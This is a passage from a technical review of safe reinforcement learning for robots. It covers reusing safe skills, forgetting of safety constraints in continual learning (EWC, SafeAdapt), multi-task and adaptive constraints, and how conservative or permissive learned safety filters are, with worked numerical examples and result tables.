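On three of the six tasks, PARROT caused more violations than learning from scratch, even though its demonstrations were all safe. Skills may increase violations by making an agent more active. An agent without a prior almost never extracts the object, while one that reaches into the container has more chances to touch it. SAFER had the fewest violations on every task and the highest success rate, although its safety advantage over PARROT on tasks 3 and 4 was small compared with the variation between runs.

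SAFER needed both additions. Without the unsafe examples, it caused over 18,000 violations across the six tasks, compared with about 2,800 for the full method. Without the safety variable, it never succeeded more than 10% of the time on the two tasks where the researchers tested that version.

These are large improvements, but the paper does not make clear whether the prior's training data excluded the six evaluation tasks. All 40 tasks also had the same type of goal, robot and hazard. SAFER therefore shows that a prior can make learning safer within a family of similar tasks, but not across tasks as different as carrying plates and fetching herbs.

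The method has a practical advantage over the guide because it needs no cost signal in the new task. The policy learns only from success, and safety comes entirely from the prior. However, the method requires a large, accurately labelled dataset that includes examples of unsafe behaviour.

### Predicting the risk of a skill

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, add an explicit check before the robot acts. Each skill is a sequence of actions, and they train a network to predict the probability that starting a given skill in a given state leads to a violation. The network is similar to a safety critic, except that it rates a whole sequence at once.

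The demonstrations contain few violations, and a skill that ended safely may still have come close to one. Zhang and Guo therefore label a skill as unsafe if a violation occurred during it, and leave all others unlabelled. If the network treated every unlabelled skill as safe, training would penalise it for correctly identifying the unsafe ones. The method estimates what share of skills are unsafe and subtracts the penalty that the unlabelled unsafe skills are expected to add. Peng and Billard use a related idea, treating a learner's states as unlabelled.

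In the new environment, the policy generates a set of candidate skills. The planner fits a bell-shaped distribution to them, draws new skills from it, keeps those with the lowest predicted risk and fits the distribution again. After several rounds, it draws one skill, and the robot carries out that skill's whole sequence of actions. The risk predictor continues to learn from the results.

The planner selects skills only by their risk, so reward affects the choice only through the policy's initial proposals. If leaving the plates on the table is always the least risky skill, many rounds of planning could push the robot towards doing nothing. A long skill also commits the robot to actions it chose before it could see their effects.

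Zhang and Guo report that their method consistently outperformed earlier methods, including Recovery RL, in several simulated robot environments. They formulate the problem as learning in one environment with the help of demonstrations, so the results are better evidence for reusing recorded skills than for transferring them to a different task.

### Policies, skills and constraints compared

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned to carry plates and now has to fetch herbs from the garden. A cost function for falls and breakages still applies, but the robot has to search for a new policy and may fall while searching. A guide policy could make that search safer, although it can't lead the robot to the herbs. Skills for walking and gripping would speed up the search, but a prior trained only on carrying plates might assign pulling a plant out of the ground too low a probability for the robot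 to try it.

A change in dynamics harms behaviour more than it harms a cost function that describes outcomes, as happened with the replayed demonstrations in Lindner and colleagues' gridworlds. A guide can adjust its actions at each step, and training it with disturbances can give it some safety margin. A skill that fixes several actions in advance is likely to be more fragile, because the robot may not respond to a slipping plate until the sequence ends.

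When familiar hazards move, a policy can adapt if it senses them. The guide could handle hazards that changed position every episode because its sensors measured their positions relative to the robot. Karimpanal and colleagues' prior could not adapt because it was tied to particular grid cells.

An unfamiliar hazard, such as ice on the garden path, is harder for all of them. If the target task gives a cost for slipping, the guide takes over after the first slip, but it was never trained on ice. Zhang and Guo's predictor could learn from a few slips which skills to avoid. SAFER's policy receives no cost signal in the new task, so the robot could slip on every trip and still earn its full reward for bringing back the herbs.

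## Do agents keep their constraints when they train on further tasks?

SAFER's skill prior stayed fixed while a new policy learned, so the new task could not erase what the prior had learned about danger. A robot that keeps training the same network lacks this protection. As it learns to fetch herbs, training changes the weights that made it grip plates firmly, and it may drop plates when it returns to the kitchen. This loss of earlier behaviour is called catastrophic forgetting. Safe behaviour can be forgotten too, and the usual remedy preserves old behaviour whether or not it was safe. Researchers can guarantee that an agent keeps an old constraint, but so far only in restricted settings, and a guarantee for the old task does not make the agent safe in the new one.

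### Measuring and reducing forgetting

In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) distinguish forward transfer, which is how much one task helps the agent learn a later one, from backward transfer, which is how much a later task improves performance on an earlier one. Forgetting is negative backward transfer. They measure forgetting by comparing the reward at the end of one visit to a task with the reward in the first episode of the next visit. If the reward falls from 2,000 to 1,500, the agent has forgotten 25%, and if it rises to 2,200, forgetting is −10%.

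This calculation leaves out safety violations, so an agent that earns the same reward when it returns to a task but breaks twice as many plates would have a forgetting score of zero.

A common way to reduce forgetting is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most in the old task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2, \qquad F_i \approx \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta^*}(a_n \mid s_n) \right)^2.$$

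Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ estimates the weight's importance from recorded states $s_n$ and actions $a_n$. It is large if a small change in the weight would greatly alter the probability of the actions the agent took.

Suppose a weight was 1 after the old task, the new task's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, and $\mu$ is 10. Without the penalty, the weight would move to 3. With an importance of 1, it moves only to 1.18, and with an importance of 0.01, it moves to 2.82. But if the new task's loss is 100 times steeper, even the important weight moves to 2.82, so EWC can reduce forgetting but does not always prevent it.

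The importance $F_i$ also depends only on what the agent did, not on whether those actions were safe, so EWC preserves unsafe behavior as strongly as safe behavior.

### Remembering how to run too fast

Coursey and colleagues tested this in 2025 on HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both robots earned reward for distance under a speed limit that never changed. Training ran for eight million steps, and every million steps the robot lost its back or front legs or got them back. A robot without its back leg has to crawl, so each condition needs a different policy. When the researchers changed only mass or friction, a single policy could handle every condition, so there was nothing to forget.

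One agent used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm that Cho and Sun built on. Another combined EWC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm without constraints. A third, called Safe EWC, did the same but subtracted five times the cost from the reward. The table gives averages for HalfCheetah over five random seeds.

| Measure | CPO | PPO with EWC | Safe EWC |
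|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, intact robot | 46.6% | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Forgetting, no back leg | 67.9% | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Forgetting, no front leg | 108% | 30.8% | 36.2% |
| Total cost per visit, intact robot | 787 | 25,044 | 680 |
| Final reward, intact robot | 2,034 | 4,690 | 2,693 |

CPO forgot more than PPO with EWC in two of the three conditions. CPO's 108% forgetting means that, on average, its reward fell below zero when the condition returned. On the intact robot, PPO with EWC received more than twice as much reward as CPO but incurred about 32 times the safety cost. Its reward did not include the speed limit, so it learned to run too fast, and EWC helped it retain that behavior.

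Safe EWC forgot less than CPO in every condition and had a similar cost on the intact robot. On the Ant, CPO lost 15% of its reward on the intact robot through forgetting. Both EWC agents performed several times better each time they returned to a condition than when they had left it, mainly because they learned slowly and were still improving. Safe EWC again had the lowest cost, at 323, compared with 874 for CPO and 11,543 for PPO with EWC.

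These results are weaker evidence about whether agents forget constraints than they seem. A robot that has forgotten how to run moves slowly, so it stays under a speed limit even if it has forgotten the limit. The agents that used the cost also continued to receive it in every condition, so they could relearn the limit whenever they broke it. CPO differs from PPO with EWC in both the basic algorithm and the protection against forgetting, which makes it hard to tell why CPO forgot more.

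### A constraint that a clumsy agent would break

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared a broader set of eight methods, including PPO on its own and two methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID. They measured forgetting as a share of the reward the agent had gained through training. On HalfCheetah, forgetting was 0.24 for PPO, PPO with EWC and CPPO-PID, but 0.59 for CPO. Training under a constraint therefore does not always increase forgetting, and the 2025 result probably reflects something particular to CPO. The researchers suggest that CPO's underlying algorithm learned the Ant task faster, so it had more reward to lose.

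They also built a test in which incompetence does not help. A simulated robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, with two million training steps each time. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal. The cost was the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 if it lay flat.

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
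| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

No method combined safety, good task performance and low forgetting. Safe EWC's low forgetting is weak evidence that it retains what it learns, because an agent that rarely completes a task has little performance to lose. The standard deviations of the costs across runs and tasks are mostly larger than the averages, so small differences in the cost column mean little.

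Safe EWC used the same penalty of 5 as before, so a mug lying flat took 450 points off the reward at every step. This may have discouraged the arm from reaching past the mug. The fixed penalty cannot fully explain Safe EWC's task performance, because the two methods with adjustable multipliers did no better.

The most direct evidence of a forgotten constraint is the rise in CPO's cost when the task changed. When the arm switched from the faucet to the button, it tipped the mug more often, although the rule about the mug was the same. The cost rose again when the button task returned later in the sequence, after the arm had practised it, so inexperience at pushing the button without hitting the mug does not seem to fully explain the increase. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets to obey the constraint when the reward changes. Safe EWC showed no such rise, though it also attempted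 much less.

Their formal definition of the problem requires the agent to stay within the cost limit of every earlier task. However, their forgetting scores use only reward or success, so the only evidence of whether agents forget constraints is the cost during training. A better test would be to return the agent to an old task, switch learning off and count violations.

### Can weight consolidation protect safety in particular?

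Coursey and colleagues tried to make EWC favour safe behaviour. Their Cost-Fisher EWC divides each recorded step's contribution to $F_i$ by one plus the step's cost, so a step in which the mug tilts by 9 degrees counts a tenth as much as one in which it stays upright. This leaves the agent freer to change the weights behind its unsafe behaviour, but doesn't push those changes in a safe direction. On HalfCheetah, the cost was 6,294, compared with 6,423 for ordinary EWC.

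They also tried adding the cost penalty to the training loss instead of the reward. The published reward, forgetting and cost were identical to those of PPO with EWC and no penalty. They suggest the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms, but a more likely explanation is that the recorded costs are fixed numbers by the time the network updates, so adding them to the loss does not change the direction of the update. An agent learns to avoid a cost only if the algorithm connects the cost to the actions that caused it, as it does when the penalty is in the reward.

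Replaying old experience during new training is another standard remedy for forgetting. On HalfCheetah, it gave the lowest forgetting, 0.17, but the agent earned less than a third of the reward it earned with Safe EWC. On the other two benchmarks, the computer ran out of memory.

EWC may work better when the starting policy is already safe under many conditions. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) first trains a policy under a cost constraint in simulations with widely varied physics, then applies EWC while the policy adapts to a real robot. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), the policy adapted with less forgetting and kept average costs under control in the conditions tested. The task stays the same in this setup, and the policy moves from many conditions to one of them, which is a milder change than a missing leg.

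### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) sets a hard limit on how far each weight can move, instead of using a penalty. It computes a region around the weights of a safe policy in which every policy is provably safe on the source task, and keeps training inside that region.

The method starts with a function that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. A programmer can often write this function as a simple rule, such as "next to a hole, do not move towards it". The algorithm uses the function to list every state that has an unsafe action, along with the safe actions in that state. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action in each of these states is safe.

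Because the most probable action can change abruptly as the weights change, the algorithm uses a smoother condition. If a state has $M$ safe actions, their total probability must exceed $M/(1+M)$. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds, so at least one of them has a probability above one third and any unsafe action has less. The condition is stricter than necessary. A policy that gives two safe actions 45% and 15% and an unsafe one 40% would still choose a safe action, but the safe actions total only 60%, which is below the threshold.

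Next, the algorithm looks for the largest box of weights in which the condition holds. Each weight $\theta_i$ may differ from its original value $\theta_i^*$ by up to $\alpha_i$. To check a box, the algorithm uses interval bound propagation, which passes these ranges through the network to compute bounds on the outputs. For example, multiplying an input of 2 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 gives a value between 1.8 and 2.2. If even the worst combination of outputs within the bounds satisfies the condition in every listed state, the whole box is safe.

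The agent can then learn the new task with any algorithm that updates the weights by gradient steps. After each update, SafeAdapt clips every weight back into its range:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\big(\theta_i^* + \alpha_i,\; \max(\theta_i^* - \alpha_i,\; \theta_i)\big).$$

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The holes were in different places in the old and new tasks. The table shows averages over ten random seeds for a four-by-four lake and a larger one with a different layout.

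| Lake and method | Hazardous states with a safe choice, old task | Runs without an unsafe move, old task | Goal reached, old task | Goal reached, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 4×4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 8×8, ordinary fine-tuning | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
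| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% | 88% |

These results measure forgotten safety directly, and they show that even a little forgetting can cause an accident. On the small lake, the EWC agent still chose safely in 94% of hazardous states, but 40% of its runs included an unsafe move, because a single bad choice on its route made a run unsafe.

In a second environment, agents had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. Agents trained with ordinary fine-tuning or EWC no longer made the safe choice in about 7% of hazardous states, but they made no unsafe moves when run on the old task, presumably because their routes did not pass through those states. Agents trained with SafeAdapt kept all of the safe choices and did as well as the fine-tuned agents on the new task.

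### What the certificate leaves open

SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the old task. In the new task, the agent still has to learn where the holes are. The paper reports how often the agent reached the goal in the end, but not how often it fell into a hole while learning.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. PPO samples actions at random during training, so the robot could make an unsafe move even on the old lake. The box also may not contain a policy that can do the new task, as Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge. The drop to 88% on the larger lake suggests that limiting the agent to the box can reduce what it learns.

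The tests made it fairly easy to combine old and new behaviour. An agent must act the same way in situations that look the same to it, but in these tests the input helped it tell situations apart. In Frozen Lake, the input identified the task, so the network could respond differently on each lake. The apple tests had no such label, but the input showed where every apple was.

The proof requires a finite set of states because the algorithm must check every hazardous one. Interval bounds also become looser in deeper networks, which shrinks the box. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states and long sequences of tasks to future work.

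### Limits on a lifetime of policies

Eleven years earlier, Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, had also kept policies safe by moving their parameters back into an allowed region. Their agent meets tasks one after another and may have to return to any of them. The policy parameters for task $t$ are

$$\alpha_t = L s_t, \qquad \text{subject to} \quad A_t \alpha_t \le b_t.$$

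The matrix $L$ holds knowledge that all tasks share, and the vector $s_t$ adapts it to one task. $A_t$ and $b_t$ express that task's safety limits, for example on joint torque.

Sharing $L$ helps the agent learn new tasks but can make old ones unsafe. Suppose a robot's grip force is a shared number multiplied by a number specific to each task, and a plate can withstand 8 newtons. If the shared number is 2 and the plate's number is 3, the force is 6 newtons. If learning to open jars then raises the shared number to 3, the force on the plate rises to 9 newtons, even though the robot has not handled a plate since. After each round of learning, the algorithm therefore finds a nearby solution that meets the limits of every task so far. For example, it might lower the plate's number to 2.6, which gives a force of 7.8 newtons.

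Bou Ammar and colleagues prove that total regret, the extra loss an agent accumulates compared with the best fixed solution in hindsight, is at most of the order of $\sqrt{R}$ after $R$ rounds. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls by a factor of ten when the number of rounds increases a hundredfold. In earlier lifelong learning methods, total regret could grow in proportion to $R$, so the average did not have to shrink.

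The designer must state these limits as linear conditions on the policy's parameters, which is easier for a maximum torque than for a rule such as "do not break plates". SafeAdapt instead derives its region from labels on actions, but this requires checking every hazardous state. Coursey and colleagues note that the 2015 experiments used simple tasks and did not measure forgetting or transfer.

### Learning the tasks together

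A robot that can practise all its tasks at once has no earlier task to forget, because each update can take every task into account. Kim, Swamy and colleagues used several tasks together to infer an unknown constraint, but here the costs are known and the difficulty is satisfying them all with one policy.

An update that helps one objective can harm another. Suppose the change that raises reward fastest moves two weights by 3 and 1, while the change that reduces breakages fastest moves them by −1 and 2. These gradients conflict because following the first alone would slightly increase breakages. Their average, a change of 1 and 1.5, raises reward and reduces breakages.

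Many methods for training on several tasks look for such compromises. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) compares several of them on ten robot-arm tasks without safety constraints. The method for moving policies from simulation to a real robot handles a conflict between reward and safety by giving the two gradients positive weights that sum to 1. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat improvement on each objective as a constraint, add the safety constraints, and solve for an update that avoids conflicts. They report that the method met its safety constraints on all the tasks they tried. However, it balances several objectives within one task, which is a slightly different problem from balancing several tasks.

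Each task also needs its own cost limit, because a limit on the average lets an agent incur more cost in the task where doing so brings the most reward. In the robot's two chores, the best policy under a separate limit of 0.2 broken plates is to stack on one evening in four, which earns 7 in the first chore and 8 in the second. If the limit applies only to the average of the two, as in Cho and Sun's method, the robot can earn more in total by carrying plates one at a time in the first chore and stacking half the time in the second. It then earns 6 and 10, but breaks 0.3 plates on average in the second chore, when guests are waiting.

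*Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets a separate limit for each task, although these limits appear to be minimum rewards, not maximum costs. In its gridworld, one policy has to serve three tasks, and the third has by far the largest rewards. Without limits, the best policy serves the third task and does very badly on the other two. With minimum rewards of 5, 50 and 500, the agent finds a route acceptable for all three. A maximum cost has the same mathematical form as a minimum reward, so the approach should carry over to safety, but this experiment did not test it.

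Joint training requires continued access to every old task or a good simulator of it, and a robot may have neither after it leaves the factory.

### Changing the constraint as conditions change

All these methods try to preserve an old constraint, but *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) starts from the concern that a constraint can go out of date. For example, the goal of avoiding collisions may stay the same while the following distance it requires changes with the traffic.

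His method, LILAC+, estimates the current conditions and predicts how they will change. In the driving experiments, these conditions are the density of traffic, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the noise in the sensors. The method uses the prediction to adjust limits such as the gap to the car in front. It also computes a ratio $\rho_t$ of how fast conditions will change to how fast the agent has recently managed to adapt, and tightens the limits when this ratio exceeds 1. Finally, it turns the remaining cost budget $B_t$ into a limit for the next step:

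$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha R_t + \beta \max(0,\, \rho_t - 1)}.$$

$N_t$ is the number of steps left, $R_t$ is the predicted risk, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With a budget of 2 and 100 steps left, the limit is 0.02 per step in calm conditions. If the risk term is 1, the limit falls to 0.01, and if the speed term adds another 2, it falls to 0.005. A safety layer replaces any action proposed by the policy that breaks a current limit.

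Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a highway, with ten random seeds.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints alone removed most of the violations. The adaptive version had about two thirds fewer violations than the fixed one but earned 8% less reward. A stricter fixed constraint might have achieved something similar, but the adaptive car kept slightly less clearance overall than the car with fixed constraints, which suggests that it was more careful at the right moments rather than everywhere.

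The method read the traffic conditions from the simulator, which made detection easy. On a real road, it would have to infer them, and Tomashevskiy warns that the constraints may be wrong if the estimate is inaccurate or conditions change in a way the predictor has never encountered. The method also used predefined rules to turn conditions into limits, so the agent did not learn for itself which constraints to relax.

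### Keeping a constraint or revising it

A robot that brakes in front of a glass door needs both kinds of method. The rule against hitting the door is the same on every floor, but the robot needs 25 centimetres to brake on a dry floor and 1 metre on a wet one. A method that preserves the network's old behaviour keeps the old braking distance as well as the rule.

Keeping the wet-floor braking distance on a dry floor only wastes time, but keeping the dry-floor distance on a wet floor makes the robot hit the door. EWC resists both corrections equally because it penalises any change to an important weight, whereas SafeAdapt treats them differently. If the old labels forbid only continuing to roll within 25 centimetres of the door, a policy that brakes at 1 metre also satisfies them, so the robot can become more careful as long as the box contains such a policy. But if the old labels require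 braking at 1 metre, the robot cannot learn to brake later on a dry floor unless it can tell the two floors apart.

If the robot can tell the two floors apart, it need not choose between keeping its old braking distance and revising it. It can use a different distance on each floor, and training on one need not erase what it knows about the other. Adaptive constraints work the same way when they tie each limit to the conditions it suits. A change the robot cannot detect, such as a gradual loss of braking power, is harder to handle because the old limit still seems to apply when it no longer does.

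*Who Improves the Robot?* recommends reassessing old safety labels against the robot's current dynamics and sensors. It also recommends checking the robot's cost estimates, uncertainty margins and possible routes back to safety before it explores further. The braking example supports using the stricter limit if this check is inconclusive.

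## When does a transferred constraint do harm?

A robot that always brakes 1 metre from a glass door will not hit the door, even on a wet floor, but it also cannot deliver a plate to a table half a metre from the door. Most remedies for missed dangers also block safe actions in this way, so a designer has to know how often each kind of error occurs and how serious it is.

When a learned constraint forbids something harmless, such as the garden, the cause is usually narrow source data. Narrow data is also why the constraint learned in the single-task maze included walls that weren't there.

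Over-conservatism means avoiding a real hazard by too wide a margin, such as braking at 1 metre on a dry floor where 25 centimetres would do. Over-conservatism can come from deliberately pessimistic estimates or from a source task that required more caution, as when an agile robot uses a constraint that Qadri and colleagues inferred from a clumsy robot. The overcautious cube-turning hand may be another case.

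A transferred constraint can fail to prevent a danger that was absent from the source task, such as ice on the garden path, or one that new dynamics have changed, as when a wet floor lengthens the braking distance. A learned penalty that prevented a danger in the source task can also fail if the new task's reward outweighs it.

Sometimes the source data include the danger but the method underestimates it. Some methods learn costs from comparisons between runs, which give the order of the costs but not their size. For example, three evenings with 0, 1 and 2 broken plates have the same order as three with 0, 1 and 20, but the averages are 1 and 7. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues that standard models underestimate the average cost and produce dangerous policies because they infer symmetric cost distributions, whereas most real costs include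 rare, very bad cases.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a chore takes 50 steps and the constraint wrongly blocks 2% of the steps the robot needs. If the errors are independent and one blocked step ends the chore, the robot finishes with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. It would finish nine chores out of ten only if the constraint wrongly blocked no more than about 0.2% of steps. If instead 1% of steps carry a danger that the constraint misses, the robot meets at least one such danger per run with probability $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%.

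In practice, errors tend to cluster. If the garden is the only spurious hazard, the robot fails exactly the chores that require the garden. A robot that can look for another route after a refusal will also finish more often than calculated.

### Moving the threshold

A safety filter refuses any action whose danger score is above a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces wrong refusals but lets more unsafe actions through. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this trade-off in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal past a block that changes position between episodes. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

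They chose the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses recorded unsafe actions to limit the share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts. For a limit of 2%, they took one unsafe action from each of 598 episodes, sorted the danger scores and used the 11th lowest as the threshold. A new unsafe action from the same distribution then has at most an 11 in 599 chance of scoring below the threshold. The method needs at least 49 recorded unsafe actions for a limit of 2% and 499 for a limit of 0.2%.

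The filter's input is a latent, a list of numbers that a network computes from camera images and the ball's position and speed. The table compares a general latent, trained to predict what happens next, with a safety latent, trained only on safety labels. The last column gives the result of the 50-step calculation for random actions, 16.8% of which were unsafe in the recorded data.

| Limit on unsafe actions accepted | Safe actions refused, general latent | Safe actions refused, safety latent | Chance of accepting an unsafe action in 50 random actions |
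|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% | 2% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% | 15% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 34% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 82% |

No threshold makes both errors small, but the safety latent gives a much better trade-off at the stricter limits. To explain the difference, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latents and actions into cells. If a filter makes one decision per cell, it must reject every safe action that shares a cell with a recorded unsafe action in order to reject all the unsafe ones. On the general latent, 96% to 97% of safe actions shared a cell with an unsafe one, compared with 44% to 46% on the safety latent.

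The general latent did not retain the block's position. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the general latent rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The missing position information therefore caused the filter to reject 484 safe actions and accept 116 unsafe ones. The filter on the safety latent made the right decision in both scenes of 86% of the pairs.

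This problem was not visible in the overall error rate. The filter on the general latent accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, close to the limit, but it accepted 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. In a maze with more blocks, it would probably accept far more than 2% of unsafe actions, even with the same threshold.

With no filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the safety latent's filter set to 2%, it reached just as many goals, and only 7% of episodes ended in a collision. With the general latent's filter, only 4% of episodes ended in a collision, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals. In the other 61%, the ball hit nothing but had not reached the goal after 60 actions.

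A calibrated threshold is also valid only for conditions like those in the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) makes this point for robots moving among other agents whose behaviour may change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour among the reasons to recalibrate. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) explains that a filter can invalidate its own calibration, because a new threshold changes how the system behaves and therefore which situations it meets. The designer then needs fresh data or another way to bound the change.

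### Known dangers in new places

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents avoid a familiar danger when only the layout is new. The agents trained on five-by-five grids, each with one goal and one lava cell, and were then tested on unseen grids without further learning. After training on 1,000 grids, a standard agent still walked into the lava on some new ones. Agents could fail in this way even when they performed perfectly on the training grids.

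Two changes reduced these catastrophes significantly. The first was averaging the value estimates of nine independently trained networks. In one example, an agent using a single network would have stepped into the lava, but the average favoured a safe move. The second was adding a blocker, a classifier trained on recorded moves to predict which ones led into lava. It rejected moves it classified as dangerous and ended the episode if no acceptable move remained. With more than 100 training grids, agents with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves.

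In CoinRun, a platform game with lava pits, combining five agents gave about the same results as using one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differ from those on the grid because the delay between mistake and catastrophe is longer. On the grid, the agent enters the lava one step after a wrong decision, while in CoinRun it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it can't correct its course in mid-air.

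These tests were mild, because the lava looked and behaved the same in every environment. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a hazard missing from the training data. Its filter judges actions with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. The model's data did not include a simulated car entering one of the forbidden regions. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped out of the region to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions can rate the approach to the region as safe.

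### Using several pessimistic critics

An agent can choose well with inaccurate reward estimates as long as they rank the actions correctly. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that correct ranking is not enough for cost estimates, because the agent compares them with a fixed limit and an underestimate can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. The paper trains several cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound on their estimates, which leaves fewer policies to choose from. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead trains its critic to give unsafe and unfamiliar actions a cost above a set minimum.

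*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and takes a worst-case estimate from them. Suppose that actions with a risk above 0.1 are off limits, as in SQRL, and that each critic's error is random with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows how using the highest of four independent estimates would then change the two errors.

| True risk | Correct decision | Error with one critic | Error with the highest of four |
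|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Allow | 21% | 61% |
| 0.14 | Block | 21% | 0.2% |

Taking the highest of the critics' risk estimates nearly eliminates missed dangers, but the agent then refuses most actions with a risk of 0.06. It also helps little if the critics make the same mistakes, and critics that learned from the same source task may all underestimate the same new danger. In the paper's tests on unfamiliar trajectories, the prediction error was largest for the simulated HalfCheetah robot, which also behaved more conservatively.

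### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Seo and colleagues also use disagreement between networks, but as a sign that the robot is in unfamiliar territory. Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent and treats strong disagreement as a failure in its own right. The safety margin becomes

$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\, \ell(z),\; \kappa\,(\epsilon - u) \,\big\}.$$

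Here $\ell(z)$ is the margin to known failures in latent state $z$, $u$ is the disagreement, $\epsilon$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. A negative value counts as a failure, so the filter steers away from known failures and from situations where disagreement exceeds the threshold.

Seo and colleagues tested different thresholds on a simulated car whose data contained no failures. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly identified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. When the threshold was loosened by 0.3, it identified 98% of safe states but only 43% of unsafe ones. When the threshold was tightened by 0.3, it identified 85% of safe states and 96% of unsafe ones. The calibration used only familiar data, so its guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not ensure that the filter detects a given share of new dangers.

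In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, UNISafe reduced failures from 30% to 20% compared with a filter based only on recorded failures. Runs that neither failed nor finished rose from 1% to 8%, and successes rose from 68% to 72%. In another version, the disagreement measure also included ordinary randomness in the environment. Failures fell to 18%, but 28% of runs went unfinished and successes fell to 54%, below the 58% achieved without any filter.

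Avoiding unfamiliar actions is also wrong when every familiar one is dangerous. If a plate is slipping and the usual grip is certain to drop it, the robot should try a movement it has never practised. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) therefore lets its recovery policy consider unfamiliar actions in such cases.

The dynamics can change without making states look unfamiliar. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery region where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks in UNISafe's ensemble agreed as much inside the region as outside it. They all predicted the old speed, and the car hit an obstacle. An ensemble that takes only the current state and the proposed action as input cannot detect such a change if both look the same as in training.

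The opposite problem occurred with a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal altered the timing of the model's predictions or delayed its camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the methods. But it often classified the situation as unfamiliar, and the arm stalled.

### Checking predictions against what happens

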